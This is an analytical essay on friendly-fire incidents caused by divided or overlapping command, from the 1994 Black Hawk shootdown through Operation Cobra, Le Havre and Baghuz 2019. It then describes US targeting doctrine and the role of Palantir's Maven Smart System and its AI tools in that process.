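The Black Hawks stayed on the en-route radio frequency, although written orders required them to switch to the one for the zone. The task force commander later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure. Changing frequency would not by itself have let the two crews talk, because the F-15s' radios hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming and the helicopters could not follow them. The fighter pilots had instructions to turn the hopping off near certain types of aircraft, but the list omitted the Black Hawk. Six months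 earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to speak to the fighters, but they did not get new radios until after the shootdown.

The identification codes also differed. Each aircraft carried a transponder, which answers a coded radio query with a code of its own. About two years earlier, the air component had introduced a separate code for use inside the zone. Air Force units received the change in their printed orders, but the electronic version sent to the Army helicopter crews left it out. The crews therefore followed their orders and answered with the wrong code. AWACS controllers had known this for months but had not corrected it.

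This is a clear case of asynchronous evolution, but it may not have caused the shootdown. The accident board blamed the wrong code for the missing reply to the F-15s' first type of query. An Air Force task force later concluded that the fighters should have displayed a reply whatever the code. A second type of query, which used a different code, produced a friendly reply for about one second and then nothing for four or five. Nobody has fully explained why, even after tests with the same F-15s.

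### Who could authorise fire

The AWACS also carried an officer called the airborne command element, who represented the air commander and could stop an attack. The rules of engagement required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to this officer, except when a threat was imminent. The officer understood that pilots needed his approval to fire unless they faced such a threat. Some pilots believed that the exception left the decision to them.

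The two helicopters were slow and flying away from the area where the refugees lived, so it is hard to see them as an imminent threat. The mission director on the ground said the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned in time to intercept them. Leveson concludes that there was no emergency and that the lead pilot broke the rules. But the full rules remain secret, so outsiders cannot check exactly how much freedom the exception gave him.

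The command officer heard the lead pilot report "engaged" to the controllers but did not intervene. He expected the pilots to ask him before firing, and he testified that he thought the word meant they were going down for a look. He had a radar screen but could not read its symbols, and he assumed the Black Hawks had landed near the border. He had the authority to stop the attack, but he did not know that one was about to happen or that the helicopters were friendly.

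Investigators have also suggested that the pilots were in a hurry because F-16s would arrive within 10 to 15 minutes and might take credit for the kill. The rivalry between the squadrons was real, but Leveson is right to be cautious about motives, because the pilots were facing possible criminal charges and their accounts changed over time.

### The disciplinary outcome

The senior director on the AWACS was the only person to stand trial, and a court-martial acquitted him. Another officer received a letter of reprimand, and nine more received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress. The wingman had a hearing on whether to charge him with 26 counts of negligent homicide but was not tried.

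GAO did not judge whether these penalties were appropriate. In a 1997 passage reproduced in US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq*, GAO explained that the Defense Department had stopped it from interviewing the officers who ran the disciplinary process, on the grounds that interference by Congress would compromise military justice.

An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes behind the shootdown, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. So many mistakes make it difficult to single out one culprit, and Leveson thinks looking for one also gets in the way of prevention. Afterwards, commanders put helicopter crews on the zone's frequency and code, told AWACS controllers to broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters, and had white stripes painted on the rotor blades.

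### Practical drift

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who wrote his doctoral thesis on the shootdown, attributed it to practical drift, in which people gradually replace written rules with local habits that suit their daily work better. Each group's habits may be sensible, and little goes wrong while the groups have little to do with one another. But when they suddenly depend on each other, the habits become dangerous because each group still expects the others to follow the written rules. The F-15 pilots, for instance, expected their jets to be the first aircraft in the zone.

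Leveson accepts much of this. She also describes how controllers kept the helicopters on one frequency to save effort, and how this became normal. She disagrees with Snook mainly about what went wrong on the AWACS.

Snook and Leveson disagree about the effect of a broken radar console, which had made the en-route controller move from his usual seat beside the zone controller. Snook thought the move explained why he never handed the helicopters over to the zone controller. Leveson replies that en-route controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. This one was also wrong about where the helicopters were, so he could not have told the zone controller their true position.

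Snook also pointed out that the crew had never trained together as a team. Leveson and colleagues listed this as a possible explanation in their 2002 paper, but by 2011 Leveson found it unconvincing, because experienced controllers and even the instructors were just as confused about who should track helicopters. She puts more weight on their commanders, who had never made clear whose job it was. A better-trained crew might have talked more, but it would still have had no agreed answer about who was responsible for the helicopters.

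Snook and Leveson also differ over why nobody corrected the helicopters' identification code. Snook cites testimony about a custom of keeping radio talk to a minimum. Leveson answers that the controllers had months to raise the matter by other means.

Her objections are persuasive, and the identification code shows a further limit of Snook's idea. The helicopter crews were obeying their written orders rather than drifting from them, but the orders were out of date. Closer supervision of the crews would not have solved the problem, because someone had to compare the Army's orders with the Air Force's.

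### A shooting across a corps boundary, 1991

Ground forces draw boundaries partly so that neighbouring units do not shoot at each other. Early on 27 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an American armoured cavalry regiment crossed the boundary between two corps, which are large formations made up of divisions. Five American engineers were waiting on the other side with a broken-down ammunition carrier. The regiment's soldiers mistook them for Iraqis and opened fire, killing one and wounding another.

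Coordination along the boundary had "disintegrated", according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995). The regiment's orders were incomplete and its maps outdated, and its commanders did not establish where their own units were. The soldiers had orders not to fire south of the boundary and not to fire unless someone fired at them first. The captain in charge said he began with warning shots, but the engineers said the first shots came straight at them. The captain's crew then reported return fire, which the engineers and some of the regiment's soldiers denied.

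After the first engineer was wounded, the captain thought the situation was under control. His superior, a lieutenant colonel, drove up and ordered his own gunner to fire without asking the captain what was happening. That burst killed Corporal Douglas Fielder about seven minutes after the shooting began. Members of the lieutenant colonel's crew had already recognised American vehicles.

The Army's investigators twice cleared everyone involved. A military lawyer who reviewed their work recommended reprimands for three of the regiment's officers and an admonition for the engineers' officer, who had not used the proper recognition signals. A senior commander withdrew one reprimand and kept the other two out of the officers' permanent files. He fully upheld only the admonition, which went to the officer whose unit had come under attack. GAO found the investigations inadequate and asked the Army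 to reconsider the discipline.

The case partly fits Leveson's theory. The shooting happened at a boundary where coordination had failed, and two officers directed fire at the same target without consulting each other. But the boundary itself was clear enough. The regiment did not know which side it was on, and GAO blamed the commanders' loss of control over their units more than the breakdown between the corps.

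### How far the theory can be trusted

An investigator who looks for overlaps and boundaries after an accident will nearly always find some. Leveson recognizes how much hindsight can shape an explanation. In 1995, a pilot flying to Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the navigation computer instead of "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. She lists seven explanations for the error, from the pilot's haste to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each would be enough on its own. Her solution is to include all seven, which gives a fuller account but does not show which mattered most.

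Leveson also writes that most accidents involve a large number of the factors in her classification. If so, finding them in the Black Hawk case is weak evidence that they caused it. A fair test would compare how often accidents happen where control is shared and where it is not. Leplat cited a steel industry study that came close to this. It found that 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage happened where groups worked together, although such areas made up only a small part of the activity. Her analysis of the shootdown includes no such figure for military flights.

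The operation had run for more than three years without an accident. Leveson attributes this to workarounds that hid the problems until the day the helicopters flew deeper into the zone than usual. But elsewhere in the same book she says they had often flown that far. The difference that day may have been a coincidence of timing, with the helicopters deep in the zone just as the F-15s arrived expecting nobody there. Investigators and planners can use the theory to decide where to look for trouble, as McCarthy (2013) did in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* for the loss of a British jet to a Patriot missile. The theory is much less useful for predicting how often trouble will occur.

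Overlap can also save lives. On 7 April 1994, a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots were preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft when the airborne command element overheard them. He told them to stop because he had worked out that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone and he feared a trap. The pilots ignored him at first, but the attack did not go ahead. If the decision had been theirs alone, they might well have fired. Air component officials told GAO that the F-15 pilots were "very upset" at the interference.

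The overlap worked that day because the command officer knew something that the pilots did not, understood what they were about to do and spoke up in time. None of these conditions held on 14 April. The wingman could have served as another check, but he looked for Hinds because his leader had just told him that the helicopters were Hinds. A second person who depends on the first person's judgement adds little protection, and may make the first more confident.

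When responsibilities overlap, someone also needs to have the final say. In the F-15 pilots' radar search, the wingman covered everything above 20,000 feet and the lead pilot everything below 25,000. The lead pilot had final responsibility for the 5,000 feet they both searched. Nobody had settled as clearly who had the final say on permission to fire.

### Software that only gives advice

Leveson argues that software can be critical to safety even if it only advises the person making the decision, though engineers sometimes claim otherwise. The person acts on what the software shows, so the software is part of the control loop and affects the outcome indirectly. To give useful advice, it needs its own model of the situation, and that model can be wrong. The person also needs to understand how the software works to know when to doubt it.

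The AWACS computer could not fire a missile or order anyone else to. When the mountains hid the Black Hawks, it kept moving their symbol across the screen using their last known speed and direction. The symbol then showed only an estimated position, and the controllers eventually deleted it. The senior director explained that they had assumed the helicopters had landed and did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture. Deleting the symbol made the picture less accurate, because the screens then showed no helicopters at all. The accident investigation did not analyse how the design of the display might have contributed.

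## Strikes under divided command, from 1944 to 2019

The Black Hawk and F-15 crews in northern Iraq served under the same general. In larger operations, authority can instead be divided between whole commands, each with its own headquarters, plans and radio networks. Their commanders must then agree on much of what a single commander could order.

### Operation Cobra, 24 and 25 July 1944

Seven weeks after D-Day, American troops in Normandy were still fighting from hedgerow to hedgerow. General Omar Bradley of the First US Army planned to break through the German line near Saint-Lô. Bombers would shatter the defences just south of a long, straight road, and General Collins's VII Corps would attack through the gap.

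Bradley commanded the troops but not the bombers. *COBRA Preparations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, describes how several airmen shared authority over the air attack. Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, supervised it. Leigh-Mallory, who led the Allied Expeditionary Air Force, chose the day and hour. Brereton of the Ninth Air Force planned the bombers' part, and Quesada, who commanded the fighter-bombers, coordinated with the ground forces. The heavy bombers came from another command, the Eighth Air Force in England.

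On 19 July, Bradley went to England and told the air chiefs that he needed the bombers to fly parallel to the road, so that bombs released too early would fall along the front instead of on his men. The air chiefs wanted to cross the road at right angles, which meant approaching over the American troops. The target was 7,000 yards wide but only 2,500 deep, and they said that so many aircraft could not pass through its narrow end in the time allowed. They also expected less enemy interference on the direct route, and therefore more accurate bombing.

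Bradley and the air chiefs also bargained over the safety distance. Bradley planned to withdraw his troops only 800 yards so they could reach the Germans before the defenders recovered from the bombing. The air chiefs asked for 3,000. They agreed to withdraw the troops 1,200 yards and to keep the heavy bombers' strikes at least 1,450 yards from them. Fighter-bombers, which flew lower and bombed more accurately, would cover the 250 yards in between.

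They reached no such agreement about the direction. According to *COBRA*, the next chapter of the Army's history, the conference ended without a formal decision. Bradley assumed that the airmen would do as he recommended, while they thought he had accepted the risk of casualties whichever way the aircraft came. Leigh-Mallory had rushed off before the end. But Quesada, also an airman, stayed throughout and was still as surprised as Bradley when the heavy bombers came in at right angles. He sent a telegram asking whether they had used "another plan". The generals had no routine like the one now used in close air support, where the pilot has to read the critical details back to the controller.

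On the morning of 24 July, Leigh-Mallory postponed the attack because of clouds over Normandy. His message reached England only minutes before the bombing was due, and nobody had set aside an emergency radio channel for reaching the heavy bombers. Most of the roughly 1,600 aircraft flew on. Many crews could not see the target and kept their bombs, but more than 300 bombers in the last formation dropped theirs. One lead bombardier, struggling with his release mechanism, accidentally dropped part of his load. The fifteen aircraft with him dropped their bombs too, and the bombs fell 2,000 yards from the road, on the American side.

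The late recall also led to deaths in ground fighting. The troops had pulled back to make room for the bombing, so Collins ordered them to fight their way forward again before the Germans could occupy the empty strip. One regiment lost 27 killed and 70 wounded doing so, and the friendly-fire figures do not include them.

Bradley later called the right-angle approach "a serious breach of good faith in planning", but his memory of what the two sides had agreed was not entirely reliable. He recalled expecting no bombs heavier than 100 pounds, although the planning documents listed 260-pound and 500-pound bombs and he had discussed the 260-pound type with his own commanders on 12 July.

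He nevertheless agreed to try again the next morning from the same direction, because changing it would have delayed the attack by several days. The airmen sent a weather aircraft ahead, told crews to fly as low as they safely could and to aim by eye, and warned bombardiers that bombs had fallen short the day before. The artillery took over responsibility for six targets north of the road.

On 25 July, 35 heavy bombers and 42 medium bombers dropped their bombs within American lines. *The Battle of France*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history, classifies all the gross errors as human. One bombardier had trouble with his bombsight, others misidentified landmarks, and a formation's commander ordered the release too soon. Low cloud had forced crews to recalculate their aim in flight, and dust and drifting smoke hid the markers meant to show them the safe line.

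The two official histories give different American casualties from the bombing:

| | 24 July | 25 July |
|---|---|---|
| *COBRA* (US Army) | 25 killed, 131 wounded | 111 killed, 490 wounded |
| *The Battle of France* (Army Air Forces) | 16 killed, 64 wounded | 102 killed, 380 wounded |

According to the notes to *COBRA*, the Army's total for the second day includes ten men killed in an artillery battalion whose losses the Army's historian added to a longer list of units. That may explain most of the gap in deaths, but it does not explain the gap in wounded.

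A parallel approach would probably have saved some of these men, since bombs released early would have landed to one side of them. But a crew that misreads its landmarks can bomb the wrong place from any direction, and on 25 July some bombs also landed well to the east and west of the target. If the air chiefs were right about congestion, Bradley had to choose between the safer direction and the short, massive attack he wanted, but no one made him choose at the conference on 19 July.

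The bombardment killed perhaps a thousand Germans and wrecked the division in its path, and VII Corps judged that its own losses would have been far greater without it. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, decided never to use heavy bombers in direct support of troops again, but later changed his mind. The air forces increased bombardiers' training, looked for better markers and tried to work more closely with the army. They were still looking for an effective radio link between ground controllers and bombers.

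### The minesweepers off Le Havre, 27 August 1944

A month later, British aircraft attacked British ships because one part of the Royal Navy had not told another where the ships were. The 1st Minesweeping Flotilla was clearing magnetic mines off the French coast so that larger warships could shell Le Havre. A separate commander, the Flag Officer British Assault Area, had to protect the landing beaches from German boats based in that port. When headquarters changed the flotilla's sweeping area, nobody repeated the signal to him, according to Weapons and Warfare's *HMS Salamander after friendly fire attack*. The family-history page *HMS Salamander (J86)* adds that nobody informed the Royal Air Force either.

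On 27 August, naval staff ordered an air attack on their own ships, not knowing that the ships were there. The wing commander leading the aircraft reported that he believed the ships were British but was ordered to press on, according to South Hams Today, a local newspaper that interviewed a veteran of the flotilla. At about 13:30, Typhoon fighter-bombers set HMS *Britomart* and HMS *Hussar* ablaze with rockets. The captain of HMS *Jason* signalled twice that friendly aircraft were attacking him. Five minutes later the aircraft attacked again, hitting *Jason*, a trawler and HMS *Salamander*, which was damaged beyond economic repair, according to MaritimeQuest's *Daily Event for August 27*.

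Friendly aircraft sank *Britomart* and *Hussar*. An Admiralty file from 1945, listed in The National Archives' *Awards to 3 officers for services when HMS Britomart was sunk* (1945), attributes the loss to them, and an inquiry blamed naval headquarters. Sources disagree on the death toll. Weapons and Warfare's figures add up to 99 on those two ships alone, while South Hams Today reports 78 killed and 149 wounded in all, and wrongly counts *Jason* among the ships sunk.

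The wing commander had seen the ships and judged them correctly. But his doubts could help only if someone checked them against the flotilla's orders, which the staff directing the attack did not have. The staff could reassure him only with the same incomplete information that had led them to order the attack. Sending the signal to one more address might have prevented this, without a new command structure.

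### The route packages in North Vietnam

Commanders can also reduce the need for such messages by keeping forces apart. The United States tried this during Rolling Thunder, its bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. The Air Force flew from land bases and the Navy from aircraft carriers. Admiral Sharp, who headed Pacific Command, supervised the campaign from Hawaii.

At first, the two services took turns over North Vietnam in three-hour slots, and the results were sometimes chaotic. According to Vietnam Air Losses' *Route Packages (Nov 1965)*, aircraft from two Navy carriers could arrive over the same area without either group knowing the other was coming.

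In late 1965, Sharp divided the country into areas called route packages. The purpose was to reduce interference between the services' missions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Route Packs in Vietnam*. The Air Force, whose fighters had the longer range, generally took the inland areas, and the Navy took those near the coast. In April 1966, General Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in South Vietnam, took over intelligence analysis and armed reconnaissance in the southernmost area. In armed reconnaissance, aircraft search for targets and attack them on the same flight. Westmoreland needed this role because supplies and troops in that area affected his battle across the border.

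In Leveson's terms, Sharp replaced an overlap area with boundaries. That made it easier to tell whose aircraft should be where, and there is no good reason to think the scheme caused friendly fire. But it made coordination harder, because no air commander below Sharp could plan the whole campaign or move aircraft to wherever they would be most useful. If cloud covered the inland targets on a day when the coast was clear, Air Force planners would have had to arrange with the Navy to send their own aircraft to the coast. Senior officers in the two services often got on well enough to make the scheme work, but it relied on their goodwill.

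### The dispute over a single air commander

Many airmen wanted to put all the aircraft in a theatre, whichever service owned them, under one air commander. General William Momyer, who commanded the 7th Air Force at the height of the Vietnam War, described this proposal in a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. This commander is now called the joint force air component commander.

The services all believed in unity of command but disagreed about what to unify. Ground forces thought everything in a battle, including air power, should serve the ground commander's needs. If an air commander could send the aircraft elsewhere, a general planning an attack could not be sure of having them when it began. After the Second World War, US Army officers feared, with some reason, that the new Air Force cared more about long-range bombing than about helping troops, and that centralised control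 would leave the Army with less support.

The airmen replied that aircraft can cross a front in minutes, while troops take days. If each ground commander controls a few squadrons, some squadrons may have little to do while another commander urgently needs help. American and British experience in North Africa had persuaded airmen that air power was least effective when commanders divided it into small groups.

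Both sides can cite Cobra. On 25 July, nearly 2,500 aircraft attacked about six square miles in under three hours. No army commander could have assembled that many from squadrons allotted to him alone. But Bradley had to accept the air chiefs' timing, and the bombers did not approach from the direction he had asked for. The best compromise seems to be the support relationship described earlier, but it works only if somebody has the authority to settle disputes such as the one over the bombers' direction.

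Unified air command took a long time to arrive. In Korea, commanders never appointed an air component commander, and each service's air arm had to coordinate with the others, according to HistoryNet. The same model carried over into Vietnam. In the 1991 Gulf War, General Schwarzkopf's air deputy coordinated most of the combat aircraft in the theatre, including allied aircraft, under a single targeting plan. At a conference during that war, speakers introduced by the Naval History and Heritage Command contrasted this arrangement with the divided command over Vietnam.

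A single air commander can decide which service's aircraft go where, which addresses the main weakness of the route packages. Having one commander helps much less when information never reaches the commander's staff. The Black Hawk shootdown happened under an air component that already had tactical control of everything flying in the zone.

### Baghuz, 18 March 2019

By March 2019, Islamic State held only a small encampment beside the town of Baghuz in eastern Syria, crowded with fighters and their families. The Syrian Democratic Forces, the local allies of an American-led coalition, had surrounded it. Task Force 9, a secret American special operations unit, ran American ground operations in Syria and could call in air strikes. The American air operations centre in Qatar watched much of the area through its own drones. U.S. Central Command oversaw both the task force and the air operations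 centre.

Normally, a planned strike passed through several checks. Drones might watch a target for days while analysts tried to tell fighters from civilians and lawyers gave legal advice. In self-defence, troops could skip most of these checks and call in aircraft directly. Self-defence also covered responses to attacks on local allies and to people who merely showed "hostile intent". By late 2018, the task force justified about 80 per cent of its strikes as self-defence, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). The New York Times later identified the strike cell that ordered the Baghuz attack as Talon Anvil and reported that it frequently sidestepped procedures for protecting civilians.

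Islamic State fighters counterattacked before dawn on 18 March. After six hours of fighting, most American aircraft had used up their weapons and left. Just Security's *Centcom’s Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) gives Central Command's version of what followed, with critical notes. Shortly after ten, allied forces in danger of being overrun asked for help. The allies reported no civilians in the area, and the nearest American special forces said they could see none. The task force's only remaining drone had a standard-definition camera, which showed none either. The commander authorised an F-15 to bomb people he believed were fighters.

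Another drone, with a high-definition camera, was circling above the same spot. Its video went to Qatar, where staff saw a crowd of women and children sheltering by a riverbank. The strike cell did not know the drone was there, and the staff in Qatar did not know a strike was coming. When the first bomb fell, an analyst typed, "Who dropped that?" The F-15 attacked again a few minutes later, as people fled.

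Central Command and The New York Times disagree about much of the rest. Central Command said the strikes hit at least 16 fighters who were attacking its allies. The newspaper reported that the high-definition video showed two or three men with rifles, none of whom seemed to be fighting. Central Command first said, as the newspaper had reported, that the aircraft dropped two 2,000-pound bombs and one 500-pound bomb, but later corrected this to three 500-pound bombs. An evaluator for the Defense Department's inspector general could not locate the footage from the task force's drone, which made it hard to compare what the commander had seen with what people in Qatar could see.

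The death count also changed. In November 2021, Central Command said 80 people had been killed: 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 whose status it could not determine. Baldor (2022) reports in *Pentagon review says troops didn't violate law in Syria airstrike* that a later review by General Michael Garrett counted 52 enemy fighters and four civilians killed, and 15 civilians wounded. That is 24 fewer deaths, with most of the uncertain cases now counted as fighters. CIVIC (2022), a group that campaigns for civilians in wars, urged the Pentagon to publish the whole review, without which outsiders cannot check how Garrett's team decided who was a fighter.

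Garrett's published findings, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), cleared the ground force commander of breaking the law of war or the rules of engagement. The commander had relied on data that was "not fully accurate", through no fault of his own, and had to be judged on what he knew. That may be fair to him, but it doesn't explain why his own side had not given him the better information. Garrett's recommendations included a review of command relationships so that different organisations would understand them in the same way.

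An earlier military investigation had recommended high-definition video for similar strikes and required the strike cell to coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft in the area. The military adopted both changes, which Just Security argues amounted to admitting that the precautions had been feasible all along, even in self-defence. The argument is more convincing for coordination than for video, because the strike cell could have asked Qatar what else was overhead without waiting for another aircraft. A strict video rule could leave soldiers without help when no suitable drone is available, so a commander would still have to weigh their danger against the risk of killing civilians.

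Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin also ordered a plan for reducing civilian harm and a dedicated centre to support it (Human Rights Watch, 2022). In December 2023 the Pentagon made its approach formal policy, and the coalition's headquarters, CJTF-OIR, then used that policy to set procedures for its commanders (CJTF-OIR, 2024).

### Which failures recur

In three attacks, someone on the attackers' own side had information that could have stopped the attack. On 24 July 1944, Leigh-Mallory knew he had postponed the attack. Off Le Havre, staff at the flotilla's headquarters knew where its ships were, and at Baghuz, the staff in Qatar could see the crowd. In each case, the people releasing the weapons did not get the information in time.

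The deadliest day of Cobra does not fit this pattern. By 25 July, Bradley knew the direction the bombers would come from and had accepted it. More information about the plan would not have prevented the errors caused by a faulty bombsight and dust. Divided command mattered mainly because Bradley could not order the bombers to approach from a different direction and did not want to lose days arguing for it.

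The strikes also differed in how rushed they were. Commanders prepared Cobra for almost two weeks, while the officer at Baghuz had to decide quickly whether to help allies under fire. Both naval headquarters in the Le Havre case belonged to the Royal Navy, so the trouble did not always lie between rival services. Secrecy was a major obstacle only at Baghuz, where it kept the air operations centre from knowing about a strike in airspace it was watching.

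The failures also differed in whether anyone knew something was unsettled. Bradley and the air chiefs had argued openly about direction, so they could have asked for a ruling before the first aircraft took off. The wing commander off Le Havre had a specific doubt and raised it. At Baghuz, the strike cell had no reason to ask for the other drone's video, because nobody had told it the drone was there. A rule that makes the cell check for other aircraft before every strike is useful because it does not depend on anyone suspecting a gap.

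## How targets are approved, and what AI software does in the process

A planned attack goes through a full set of checks, unlike the self-defence strike at Baghuz. American staff now do part of that work in AI software. The main American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It brings intelligence from many sources onto one map, marks possible targets and sends strike requests to the people who approve them.

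### Targets planned in advance

Suppose American planners want to cut off an enemy army's fuel. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 targeting manual, which predates new doctrine from April 2026, they start with the whole fuel system, from wells and refineries to depots. They look for the parts the enemy needs most and can least protect or replace. A large refinery may be a poor choice if the army has months of fuel in storage, while losing one depot near the front could stop its tanks within days.

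Analysts then open an electronic folder on the target and record the depot's function, exactly where a weapon should hit it and any legal concerns. This work, called target development, ends when the folder holds enough information to meet the operational and legal requirements for an attack.

If the analysts may have misjudged the depot's purpose, or civilians may also use it, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion, known as vetting. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not properly examine every target. The commander still has the authority to attack if the agencies have doubts, and bears the same risk even if they agree.

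The next check is validation, in which a board or similar body confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The depot then goes on the list of validated targets, or on a restricted list if conditions apply to attacking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places, which doctrine does not treat as targets.

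For each planning period, staff merge the component commanders' nominations into one ranked list and draw a line below the last target they expect to have enough aircraft and weapons to strike.

Specialists also work out which weapon to use and how many, a task known as weaponeering. For each option, trained staff estimate the likely harm to civilians and their property. A smaller bomb might spare houses beside the depot that a 2,000-pound bomb would endanger, but it might leave half the fuel tanks standing. Commanders may not base their decision on these estimates alone. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the region, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president.

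The legal adviser considers, among other things, whether the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The joint force commander or a delegate then approves the ranked list, and headquarters issue orders to the units. Before the attack, staff must still confirm that the depot is worth hitting and that its location is correct.

### Targets found during operations

A missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel may be gone before staff issue the next target list. Planners can prepare for this by deciding in advance how to attack a launcher and waiting for someone to find one. Other targets are unexpected. In both cases, staff use a faster sequence of six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Planned targets go through the same steps, but the staff are mostly confirming earlier decisions.

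For the launcher, staff have to fit much of the process used for the fuel depot into the fourth step, "target". They validate the launcher, match a weapon to it, estimate civilian harm, check the legal limits, make sure friendly forces are out of the way, and obtain approval, perhaps while the launcher is preparing to fire. The same general intelligence standards apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know the target in less detail. An aircraft that can both find and attack a target can shorten the sequence further, with much less coordination before it fires.

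*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (CSIS) and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), both from Washington research centres, describe Maven's functions. These fit into the six steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Who formally decides | What the software does | What it passes on | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence and operations staff, under the commander's priorities | Marks possible targets in video and satellite images | A labelled box on the screen | The object in the box, but rarely what the software missed |
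| Fix | Staff who confirm the target's identity and position | Puts reports from different sensors on one map | A label and a location | Whether independent sources agree |
| Track | Staff who assign the drones and other sensors | Updates the map and looks for patterns over time | A current position or a pattern of movement | Whether it is still the same object, if a sensor has kept it in view |
| Target | The target engagement authority, with legal advice | Ranks available aircraft and other weapons, and routes the request for approval | A ranked set of options | The no-strike list, the damage estimate and the reasons for the ranking, if the software displays them |
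| Engage | The commander of the attacking force, then the controller or crew | Sends the order to the chosen unit | Coordinates and instructions | Whether the order matches the approved target and whether anything has changed |
| Assess | Intelligence staff, then the commander who may order another attack | Displays new images and stores damage reports | A record of the result | Whether the weapon hit, but less easily whom it killed |

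In Maven's display, yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a weapon for each target. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target, compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the attack and watches the result, all in one program.

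Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that commanders should not use AI methods that cannot explain their results. Commanders are responsible for judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, and they can't do so if nobody knows why the software picked the target. Yet he also recommends deep learning for recognising targets, even though its results are hard to explain.

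The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. An analyst can see whether a yellow box contains a missile launcher without knowing why the model drew it. But if software has inferred from phone records and past movements that a house is a headquarters, the analyst can't confirm that from a picture of the house and needs to know the evidence behind the inference.

Damage assessment has a similar difficulty. Crifasi points out that to "destroy" a target, in the military sense, means to stop it from doing its main job for the rest of the mission. A photograph of a burning radar station may not show whether the enemy can get it working again by morning.

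### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones had filmed around the clock with no one reviewing the footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran the project day to day. According to Katrina Manson, a reporter who interviewed him weekly for a year, he wanted to bypass the intelligence bureaucracy and give AI directly to the people planning operations. She discussed her book on the project with Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

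Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main contractor. "Maven" still refers to a wider programme, which includes the computer-vision models that recognise objects in images. Maven Smart System is the platform where users see the results and act on them.

Much of its development took place in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that deploys at short notice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well. That December, the corps held the first of its Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practise finding, approving and firing at targets. MeriTalk reported that the digital targeting process took 743 minutes, or more than twelve hours.

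The corps and its contractors improved the software in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises, with company engineers working beside the soldiers. When soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco also found that operators sometimes switched an algorithm off when they saw its accuracy fall. This check was useful, but it relied on users who knew the software well. A headquarters that received Maven later, without engineers on site, might not notice when accuracy falls.

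Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that before Maven, staff had moved targets by hand between eight or nine systems. By September, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems used to analyse data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Each manual transfer risked a mistyped coordinate, but it also gave another person a chance to question the target. Commanders who remove these transfers may therefore need to add back some opportunities for people to question targets.

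The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. By early 2026, every American combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a particular region or field) had licences. In March 2026, the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget.

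Maven also contains large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system. In 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon moved to replace Claude.

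### Twenty people and two thousand

The common claim that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000 is based on Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to a development exercise. It compared the XVIII Airborne Corps's targeting cell, of roughly 20 people, with the cell that handled time-critical targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". With Maven, the corps could match the older cell's performance.

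The corps fired at practice targets in an exercise, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war. Probasco deliberately left out operational details and gave no measure of performance alongside the staffing figures, so readers cannot tell whether the two cells were equal in speed, number of targets, accuracy or all three. It is also unclear whom the staffing figures count. The 2,000 seem to include many people who supported the Iraq cell from outside it. The corps also had outside help, from at least 21 software and AI companies, but the 20 probably don't include those companies' engineers.

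Later versions of the claim are simpler and stronger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that 20 soldiers in 2022 did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003, and cite a 2024 analysis with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. CSIS dates the same result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises. Tom's Hardware describes it as comparable "targeting output", which suggests a count of targets that Probasco did not give.

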